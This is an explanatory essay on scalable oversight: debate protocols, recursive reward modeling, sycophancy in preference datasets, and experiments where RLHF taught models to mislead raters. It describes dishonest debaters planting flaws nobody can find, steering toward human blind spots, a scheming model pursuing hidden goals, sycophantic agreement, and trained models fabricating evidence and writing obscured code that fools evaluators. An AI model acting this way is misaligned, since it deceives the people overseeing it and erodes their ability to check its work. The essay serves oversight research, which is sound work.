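Recursive reward modeling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, keeps a person as the rater and adds AI assistants. A company first uses ordinary human feedback to train AI systems on tasks that people can judge. Those systems then help people rate a harder task, and the system trained on those ratings helps with a harder one still. For example, someone rating a 200-page medical review might have one assistant check the statistics and another check whether the cited trials support the review's claims. People would already have rated each assistant on easier work of the same kind. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, point out that the method still needs correct labels for the easiest tasks, and that errors in those labels can spread to the harder ones.

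Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification, a closely related method that divides the work into asking, answering and checking. In amplification, a person breaks a question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. In debate, the opponent decides which part of an argument to examine, which matters when there are too many parts for a person to know where to look.

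### Flaws that neither debater can find

The debate about primes works because the opponent can always tell which half is wrong. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 account of experiments with human debaters and judges, reports that opponents often can't do this. On the physics questions they studied, a dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew contained a fatal error that neither could find. They call this an obfuscated argument.

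One example is a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If it could reliably tell which, round after round, it could factor the number.

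Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for a dishonest debater. It picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, argues for that subclaim, and repeats. After many rounds, it has probably introduced several false claims that it can build on, though it doesn't know which claims are false.

Dishonest arguments of this kind are hard to police because honest arguments can also be long, and one bad step may ruin them too. In both cases, one debater says a flaw is unlikely and the other says there is probably one somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking a single step at random finds it 0.1% of the time.

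Barnes and Christiano found remedies for simpler tricks, but not for obfuscation. To stop debaters from changing what they meant by an ambiguous statement, they propose saving a copy of the debater at the moment it makes the statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. This separates the roles of a system and its earlier self by withholding information, much like hiding a labeler's verdict from a judge.

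### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job so that it no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim in turn.

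The score for each round depends on the difference between the estimator's earlier probability for a claim and the probability implied by its new estimates for the claim's parts. In the last round, it depends on the difference between the estimator's probability and a human judgment. The prover gains points if the estimator was off in the direction the prover predicted and loses points if it was off in the other direction. Later rounds carry more points, so an honest prover that exposes the estimator's error in a late round more than recovers its earlier losses.

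Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover then challenges one of these estimates as too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1 points, but one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. Challenging the estimate as too high also gains nothing on average. Under the older rules, the opponent would have had to point to the false subclaim and would usually have picked a true one.

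Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always protect itself in roughly this way, on average over many questions, using not too much more computation than the prover. But the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

An honest prover can win too, but only with an argument that is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. They measure this with a number ρ: if each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, however the errors fall. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, when in fact two thirds do. It takes errors in a quarter of the favorable studies to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, ρ is 100, and 1% per step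 is enough to guarantee nothing. (The 2025 version of the theorem defined stability differently and contained an error, which three additional authors found and fixed in the version of July 2026.)

An honest prover loses if it has only fragile arguments for a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer account of the protocol, praised the mathematics but said it didn't solve her original examples. She had asked how to tell long, fragile, honest arguments from dishonest ones, and a rule that rejects both doesn't do that. How much this limits the protocol depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, which nobody knows.

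It is also unclear whether training can produce such debaters. Guan and Hou tried with small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on questions about long reading passages, with larger AI models as the final judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover hardly changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn. They may be right, but models that can't yet split a claim sensibly are a weak test of that explanation, and the experiment didn't get far enough to test obfuscated arguments.

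### What stays together

All of these designs separate arguing from judging. In ordinary RLHF, the judge evaluates a model's answer on its own, whereas in debate a rival has an incentive to point out its flaws. The recursive designs also separate the sub-questions, so a judge who decides only whether a particular trial had a control group is less likely to be swayed by liking the conclusion.

The two debaters are usually the same model. Irving and colleagues want them evenly matched, because a stronger debater could tell lies that a weaker one can't refute, and using one model for both is the easy way to match them. Irving, answering a comment on the account he wrote with Brown-Cohen, said that any such scheme needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". The drawback is that if the model is mistaken about something, both debaters are mistaken and neither will object, so debate can at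 best bring out what the model knows. Two copies of one model may also find it easier to coordinate against the judge.

Even if 1,000 people each judge a different part of a question, they will have much the same blind spots. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a company would have to show before it could rely on debate to keep an AI research agent honest. Their main worry about the judges is systematic error. An AI model would stand in for the human judges most of the time, so the company would have to show both that people aren't systematically wrong too often and that the model doesn't add too many errors of its own. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest things to get, and suggest testing people on questions with known answers, though the results might not carry over to questions without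 known answers.

Prover-estimator debate may even make a shared bias easier to exploit, as Charlie Steiner argued in another comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account. Suppose people tend to rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one to debate next, so it can steer toward questions that people get wrong. The estimator could predict people's mistaken answers and give those, but the answers may contradict one another, and the prover could then point out the contradiction.

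Irving agreed that this was a big problem. He thinks of debate as a shortcut for a much larger process in which people would judge every branch of every argument. If their biases would make the full process give a wrong answer, even a perfect shortcut would give the same wrong answer.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

In May 2025 Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a way to build some tolerance for human error into the rules. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats the human judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer, possibly with some randomness. He assumes that the oracle isn't wrong too often, but that nobody knows where it is wrong:

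P(the human is wrong about *x*) ≤ ε, where *x* is a question drawn from a distribution μ.

The distribution μ gives the frequency of each question. With ε = 0.01, people may be wrong, even systematically, on 1% of questions, weighted by frequency.

One debater, the defender, argues that a claim is true, and the other, the challenger, tries to refute it. Before the debate begins, the challenger picks a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the human answers one of those questions during the debate, the challenger can replace the answer with any other.

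If there are 1,000 possible questions, all equally likely, and ε is 1%, the challenger can overwrite ten answers. If people get ten or fewer questions wrong, perhaps including whether antibiotics work against viruses, the challenger can correct them all, so a false claim can't win by relying on human error. But the challenger can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, so a true claim loses if it depends on a single answer or on the majority of 19 answers. A true claim that depends on the majority of 21 answers survives by 11 to 10, provided that people got all 21 right.

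If both debaters have unlimited ability, the game reaches an equilibrium where neither can do better by changing its strategy. The defender can then win if and only if it has an argument that holds up no matter which ε-fraction of the answers is wrong. As with stability, this makes the game safer but prevents the defender from winning with true claims that depend on one or two judgments.

Irving is less sure what happens with real debaters, which have limits. A challenger can only correct errors that it can find and describe, and it can't write out in advance what it would do with every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of the challenger at the start and asking the copy about each question as it comes up, resetting it every time so that its choices can't depend on how the debate is going. Random questions drawn from μ would show whether it overwrites too many. However, the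 copy would need to have worked out a great deal before the debate began, and Irving doesn't know how to get around that.

### A fraction of which questions?

Irving himself points out that the protocol is misleading unless μ is specified. It could be the distribution of questions people normally get or the distribution that trained debaters end up asking them, and the two can be very different. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of normal questions, and the debaters learn to steer half of all debates into that 1%. The judge is then wrong half the time, even though the assumption about normal questions still holds.

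Using the debaters' own questions avoids this gap, and a company can observe those questions by running the debaters. But the company has to assume that people are rarely wrong on them. That is harder to believe, because training has shaped the questions and has given any debater that benefits from human error an incentive to find ones people get wrong.

Wei Dai, a commenter on Irving's post, asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people to be verifiable by experiment, but Dai objected that many of the questions debate is meant for have no true answers to compare the human answers with.

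Irving replied that there are roughly two options. A company can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance by giving a team of experts extra time. If it also knows μ, which is hard, it can compare those answers with the ordinary judges' to get some idea of ε. The other option is to choose ε by what the company can afford, raising it until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it a little. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing".

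The reply only partly answers the objection. A comparison with experts reveals only the mistakes that experts don't make themselves. The other method finds the largest ε at which the system is still useful, but it doesn't measure people's actual error rate, which could easily be higher.

Dai also worried that true claims would become impossible to defend. The questions that bear on any one claim may be a tiny share of all questions, so a challenger that knows the claim in advance could overwrite all of them. The challenger does know the claim in advance in Irving's version with the saved copy, and Irving's reply didn't address this point. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected to the oracle model itself, in which the chance of an error depends only on the question. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and their mistakes under manipulation are predictable.

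### Putting the answers back together

Even if people judged every small question correctly, someone would still have to combine the answers. Irving and colleagues raised this problem in 2018. They thought debate could handle many pieces of evidence when the pieces simply add up, but they weren't sure about other cases.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the gap is serious. They imagine a company whose AI agents do much of the research on whether the next model is safe. The company has to combine that research into one probability that the model isn't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. The studies are bound to have errors in common, because the agents share training data and often weights, the human reviewers share biases, and the research relies on the same methods and assumptions.

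In their example, ten papers each give evidence that the model isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we start from even odds and each paper triples the odds that the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming drops to about one in 59,000. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are therefore uninformative, the chance of scheming is about one in 20. Each paper may have no mistakes of its own, so a debate about any one of them could reach a correct verdict without correcting the overall estimate.

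An opponent could attack the way the papers are combined. The judge would then have to decide how closely the papers' errors are linked, which is harder than deciding whether a given paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues note that errors can be correlated across a whole group of papers even when no two papers' errors are correlated. They add that debate and recursive reward modeling assume one person can judge each part correctly, but that experts may well disagree about, for example, how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

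Prover-estimator debate partly handles this. The protocol tests the estimator's probability for one subclaim at a time, not whether errors in different subclaims are correlated. The stability condition compensates by allowing for the worst possible arrangement of errors. That is safe, but it loses most of the benefit of having many pieces of evidence. If a conclusion follows the majority of eleven papers, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrong conclusion is 18% in the worst case, compared with 0.03% if the errors are independent.

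Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a claim with enough independent evidence behind it always has a stable argument. To use that result, one must know that the evidence is independent. They list as an open question whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if they are independent.

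## What preference datasets show about who does the labeling

If people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts than to other people's, the datasets that companies use to train reward models should show the difference. Nobody built the large public datasets to test this, so their evidence is only suggestive.

Anthropic researchers made an early attempt to find out what such data reward in *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, published in 2023. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic had collected for training its own models. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a simple model to the human choices:

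P(people prefer A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they don't differ. Each α is the weight people seem to give that feature when the others are equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. People also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but optimization can amplify even a small effect. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which doubles the odds of the favored answer at an optimization strength of 3.

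The researchers also optimized answers against the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human choices. Stronger optimization made some kinds of sycophancy more common and others less common. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of many candidate answers, the chosen answers were more truthful if they first showed it a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The reward model could apparently distinguish truthful answers better than it did in its ordinary scoring.

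The finding about beliefs leaves a gap in the evidence on role separation, because the people who rated answers in HH-RLHF had also written the prompts. "The user's beliefs" were therefore the rater's own, or at least ones the rater had chosen to express. The result would be the same whether raters preferred answers that matched their own views or answers that deferred to the user. The feature also covers agreement with true beliefs, which nobody should want to train away.

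### Agreement that is warranted and agreement that isn't

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 study from Meta Superintelligence Labs, deals with the second problem. It uses an automated judge, called a grader, to find the claims in a user's message and label each one as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on values or faith, or unverifiable. The grader then scores how each answer treats the claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. For example, a user's claim that antibiotics will clear up their cold is invalid. An answer that corrects it scores near 0, and one that supplies a dosing schedule scores near 6. The grader also flags inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that needs correction.

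The Meta researchers applied the grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (a public website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots) and Community Alignment (a collection of choices by people in five countries). They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept the roughly 41,800 in which the user made at least one claim. Raters in Community Alignment choose one of four answers, so the researchers turned each choice into three pairs.

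The main measure, the gap, is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column below excludes ties.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | How often the more agreeable answer wins when the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
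| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

Without the ties, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are indistinguishable, and Community Alignment is close to a coin flip.

Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable, because a rater who prefers to have a correct statement confirmed is doing the job properly. On valid factual claims, the gap is +14.5% in HH-RLHF, +14.2% in Chatbot Arena and +4.1% in Community Alignment. The datasets differ most on invalid claims about morals or other people, where the gap is +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. One of the study's moral questions involves a tenant whose landlord ignored mold and who now wants to ruin the landlord's ratings from several fake accounts.

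The results for the inappropriate agreement flag are less dramatic. The preferred answer was more likely to have the flag by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These differences are small partly because, in 80–87% of pairs, either both answers had the flag or neither did. When both answers go along with a mistake, the rater's choice can't teach the model to correct it, whoever wrote the prompt.

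When only one of the answers was flagged for unwarranted agreement, it won 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Raters reacted more strongly to the opposite error, wrongly challenging a valid claim. When only one answer did that, it lost 74% of the time in Chatbot Arena and about 60% in the other two datasets. Some of what looks like a preference for flattery is therefore raters rightly rejecting unwarranted corrections.

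The study calls the overall preference for agreement weak, which is a fair description of the votes. But the researchers audited the labels without training a model on them, and training can magnify a small preference. If we treat the 58% win rate in HH-RLHF as a uniform reward gap, an optimization strength of 3 would about double a 15% rate of inappropriate agreement. This is a rough estimate, because the real effect would vary from prompt to prompt.

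The grader is also a weak point. It matched the majority of three human labelers on 275 of 299 test items, but on the preference data, two other AI models agreed with it only 54% and 61% of the time about which answer in a pair was more validating, or whether they tied. All three models' grades showed a positive overall gap in each of the three datasets, and the gap was always smallest in Community Alignment. Community Alignment's place below the other two is therefore fairly solid, but this check doesn't support the results for smaller slices of the data.

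### Who wrote the prompts

The datasets' documentation doesn't support reading the table as a comparison between people rating answers to their own prompts and people rating answers to someone else's.

The Meta study describes HH-RLHF's crowdworkers as choosing answers "as if they had written the requests", but they had actually written them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a worker typed a message, saw two possible answers, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation. This is author-coupled labeling, but self-agreement requires a belief that the rater really holds, and a worker could easily ask about a problem they didn't have or state an opinion they didn't hold. Anthropic paid the workers to have conversations and selected them largely for how sophisticated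 and varied those conversations were.

Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Labelers who hadn't written the prompts would probably have made the same mistake if they were equally rushed.

Chatbot Arena is author-coupled too, and its users are more likely to mean what they write. Visitors enter any prompt they like, see answers from two models, and vote for one, call a tie or reject both (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site gives them no grading standard because its designers thought one would be hard to apply consistently across so many people. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which uses Arena votes to study changes in people's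 standards, points out that voters learn the models' names only after voting. That keeps a model's reputation from affecting the vote, but voters still know exactly what the prompt's author believes, because they wrote the prompt themselves.

For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) asked each annotator to rate answers to some prompts that the project supplied and to others that the annotator wrote. Conversations ran for two to four turns, and annotators wrote every prompt after the first turn. They would therefore have written at least half of the prompts even if the project had supplied every opening prompt. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in 26 conversations, or about 2.6 per conversation, which suggests that the share they actually wrote is above 60%.

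The Meta study therefore compares two author-coupled datasets with one that is mostly author-coupled. They also differ in many other ways.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt writer | The rater | The rater | The rater or the project at first, then the rater |
| Raters | Paid crowdworkers, with a small group doing most of the work | Unpaid visitors to a website | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries |
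| Instructions | Choose the more helpful and honest answer | Vote for the better answer | Choose the preferred answer |
| Answers compared | Two, mostly from Anthropic's own models | Two, usually from different models | Four, with most of the opening answers written to reflect different values |
| Examples with claims about what the user is like | 13% | 10% | 37% |

### How much the contrast supports separation

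Something other than who wrote the prompt must account for much of the difference between datasets in how strongly raters reward agreement. The overall gaps do fit an explanation based on authorship, since they are similar in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where raters wrote the prompts, and different in Community Alignment. But for invalid moral claims, the gap in HH-RLHF is 20 points below Chatbot Arena's and only about six points above Community Alignment's. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the gap also grows from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but shrinks from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

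Chance may also account for some of it. The study reports any slice with more than 100 pairs, and in a slice near that size, sampling error alone could move a gap by about 14 points in either direction, which is too much to distinguish +3.4% from −2.3%.

The answers labelers chose between are another likely cause. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots tend to give answers with similar values, even across different models. In 60–80% of cases, a model that produced four answers independently gave none that leaned toward traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. So for Community Alignment's opening prompts, they had one model write three answers together, with instructions to make them diverse, and added a default answer. Answers designed to differ in their values may not differ much in how much they validate the user, which could explain why 70% of the pairs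 are ties. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers often come from different models, so the more agreeable one may win because its model also writes better. The gaps aren't adjusted for writing quality.

The Meta researchers checked whether language explains Community Alignment's small gap, since two thirds of its comparisons aren't in English. Among the English examples, the gap was just as close to zero, at +0.7%. Among raters in the United States, the results varied by type of claim. These raters favored the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims and by 7.0 points on invalid claims about the user's own actions or work, but they favored the less agreeable answer by 14.2 points on contested claims about what the user is like. Each of these results rests on fewer than 400 pairs, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Community Alignment's raters generally penalize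 undue agreement.

Variation in the gap with the prompt writer's tone may be a better clue to the role of authorship. The grader labeled how open the writer seemed to feedback. In Chatbot Arena, the gap on contested claims was +18.8% when the writer seemed to want validation or sounded defensive, compared with +6.0% when the signals were mixed. On invalid claims from writers who invited criticism, it was −3.5%, so these voters slightly preferred the answers that challenged them. One would expect this pattern when the writer is also the rater, since a stranger wouldn't share the writer's mood. A reward model trained on such votes can learn to favor agreement when the writer is defensive and honesty otherwise.

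Even this pattern isn't uniform. On unverifiable claims in HH-RLHF, the gap was larger for open writers (+8.4%) than for defensive ones (+5.6%), perhaps because people paid to make conversation are less defensive than their messages sound.

These data fit the theory that separating the roles would reduce sycophancy, but they also fit the theory that it would make no difference. The Meta researchers suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data to avoid rewarding agreement when users need correction, but they don't recommend separating the roles.

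Community Alignment could support a closer comparison than any made with the figures above. It contains 2,582 supplied prompts, each rated by at least ten people, and the same annotators also rated answers to opening prompts they wrote themselves. The raters, instructions and method of producing answers would be the same for both sets. The topics would differ, and the comparison would work only if enough of the supplied prompts contain mistaken claims. The Meta study breaks its results down by language, country, topic, validity and openness, but not by who wrote the prompt.

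### A preference for gentle wording

So far sycophancy has meant agreeing with a claim, but many requests for advice don't contain one. If someone asks how to deal with a difficult coworker, an answer can still flatter them by assuming that the coworker is the problem. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this social sycophancy and defines it as excessive protection of the user's self-image. Its test, ELEPHANT, looks for five behaviors: offering sympathy without criticism, siding with the user on a moral question, hedging, suggesting ways to cope but not ways to change the situation, and accepting a questionable premise.

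Cheng and colleagues tested whether these behaviors were more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, using 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. They measured four of the five behaviors, leaving out moral questions. Preferred answers were significantly more sympathetic and more hedged, but they were no more likely to suggest only ways of coping or to accept the user's premise.

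Labelers favored the two behaviors that concern an answer's wording, while the two that concern its substance made no difference. This is less worrying than a general preference for flattery would be, but it resembles Shapira and colleagues' result that labelers can reject crude flattery and still train a model to flatter tactfully. *From Preference Data to Personalization* summarizes later work by Cheng and others, which found more social sycophancy in the preferred answers of four datasets, though the differences were again small.

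Two thirds of the requests came from PRISM, where raters wrote their own prompts. Another 99 came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the answers. Cheng and colleagues cite LMSYS-Chat-1M for the rest, but Chiang and colleagues describe that dataset as having conversations but no human preferences, so it is unclear who chose those answers. The result is mostly about people judging advice they asked for. It can't show whether strangers would value sympathy less, or whether they should, since an upset person may have good reason to want a kind answer.

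Strangers seem less gentle than chatbots when they write the answers themselves. Cheng and colleagues compared chatbot and human answers to about 3,000 advice questions. The chatbots offered sympathy without criticism in 76% of cases, and the people did so in 22%. The comparison is more relevant to demonstrators than to labelers, but a paid demonstrator following a company's style guide may sound more like the chatbots.

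### What a stranger misses

An outsider's ratings are only useful if the outsider can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers hold conversations of about ten turns with GPT-4o or a Llama model, then rate them from 1 to 5. Some workers talked about an emotional experience, and others asked about a topic such as the piano. For 96 of the 314 conversations, the same questions were also answered by three outsiders, who read the transcript and were told to rate the conversation as if they were the user.

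The outsiders were poor at predicting how much the user had liked a conversation. Their average score correlated with the user's at 0.35 for the informational conversations and at 0.14 for the emotional ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet the two groups' average ratings of the emotional conversations were almost identical, at 3.50 for outsiders and 3.47 for users, so a company that compared only averages would have missed the disagreement.

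In one conversation, a user said they were about to make a big move, and the chatbot called this exciting and asked how they felt. The user gave the conversation the lowest possible rating for preference, while the outsiders gave it an average of 3.67. In another, a user said they had been ready to do their taxes over the weekend. The chatbot joked that they were "cutting it close", and the user had to explain that they had left several days to spare. This user rated the chatbot's style a 2 for similarity to their own, while the outsiders gave it 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suspect that the user noticed having to adapt to the chatbot, while the outsiders noticed only that the two styles had converged by the end.

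Numaya and colleagues found that users liked conversations much more when they felt the chatbot talked like them, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 in the two settings. Outsiders' ratings of that similarity were almost unrelated to users' own ratings. Outsiders may miss something users want, or a feeling of kinship may sway users' judgment, which would make an outsider who doesn't feel it the better judge. The study had no independent measure of quality, so we can't tell from its data which explanation is right.

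Some of the mismatch is also noise. The outsiders agreed poorly with one another, as people often do when they rate twenty messages with a single number. Choosing between two answers is easier, and Chiang and colleagues report that outside experts agreed with Chatbot Arena users' votes 72–83% of the time. The votes on which they differed could still reflect a modest bias toward agreeable answers.

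Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in a separate survey, in which 15,000 people rated answers to prompts they hadn't written. The respondents, they note, might have applied different criteria to answers to their own prompts.

A direct test would use prompts in which people sincerely state a mistaken belief. Each prompt would have two answers, one agreeing with the belief and one correcting it, and either the prompt's author or a stranger, chosen at random, would compare them. Asking the strangers whether they share the belief would separate agreement with their own views from deference to the user. Showing some of them the question without the user's opinion would reveal how much deference depends on knowing it. None of the studies above did this. Numaya and colleagues came closest by having users and outsiders rate the same conversations, but they weren't studying mistaken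 beliefs.

### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

OpenAI used users' ratings of their own conversations to train the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it said in a longer account that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

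This explanation works even if the new signal is weak. In the invented example from the theory section, authors' ratings gave agreement a reward advantage of 1.39, and ratings from strangers who didn't defer gave it a disadvantage of 0.24. In a weighted average of the two rewards, agreement would have the advantage once the authors' ratings had more than about 15% of the weight. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave its reward signals, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for GPT-4o.

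Users' ratings also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. They were again judging answers to their own prompts, so the test was likely to share any bias in the new training signal. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy, but some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. Like the users, these testers had judged answers to their own prompts, but they had more experience with the models and their job was to look for problems. OpenAI went with the users' ratings and later said that this had been the wrong call.

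## Training experiments in which models learn to mislead their raters

Users liked the GPT-4o update, but their conversations had no answer key, so nobody can say how often the answers they liked were wrong. In experiments, researchers can measure both approval and correctness. They train a model on a rater's approval, using tasks whose right answers the researchers already know, and check whether the two rise together.

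### Convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. For QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. For APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average.

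The rewards were stand-ins for human approval. For the reading questions, the researchers trained one reward model on verdicts that people had given on similar arguments in an earlier debate study, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they watched how their evaluators checked programs. The evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

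Then 35 readers from the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, reward from the earlier study's judges | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
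|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often evaluators approved an answer (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Evaluators who made more mistakes after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The headline increases of 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS come from the second row. With the first reward, readers choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time.

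Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot, because they cited irrelevant evidence or ended up defending the other option. After training, the model made up better evidence and argued consistently for one side. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed those. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

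Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose far less. This suggests that the cause was the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning in general.

### What the raters couldn't see

In late 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the original result came from bugs. They accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they say the reading experiment left the model little to learn except how to mislead.

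The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question. In their rerun, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

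They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text accounts for most of the lost learning, and the new model or the reasoning step must explain why accuracy stopped falling. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also found that the programming setup had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain a model with the full text.

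Wen and colleagues replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said that truncation is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

That second point has some merit. An ordinary reader needs about 15 minutes for one of these passages, and the evaluators had three, so both the reward model and the people had to judge arguments largely by how they sounded. The experiment is good evidence that training against a rater who can't check produces arguments that persuade other raters who can't check. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens when the model and its raters have the information they need, and the 24-point rise is a poor estimate of what would happen in a well-built pipeline.

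### Whether weaknesses carry over to other people

The questions, the example arguments and the training labels for both reading rewards each came from a different group of people, and none came from the Upwork readers who gave the final verdicts. Wrong answers still became more convincing even with most of the roles separated, so the model had learned to exploit something that was not specific to the original labelers. Most likely, it exploited the fact that nobody involved could check the whole passage, and a second person with the same three minutes can't do much about that.

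The programming experiment is weaker evidence on this point because the researchers modeled the reward on their own evaluators' habits, but it gives some idea of how alike the evaluators were. Two students' verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63, only slightly higher than the 0.59 correlation between a student's verdict and the reward, which was based on two trivial tests.

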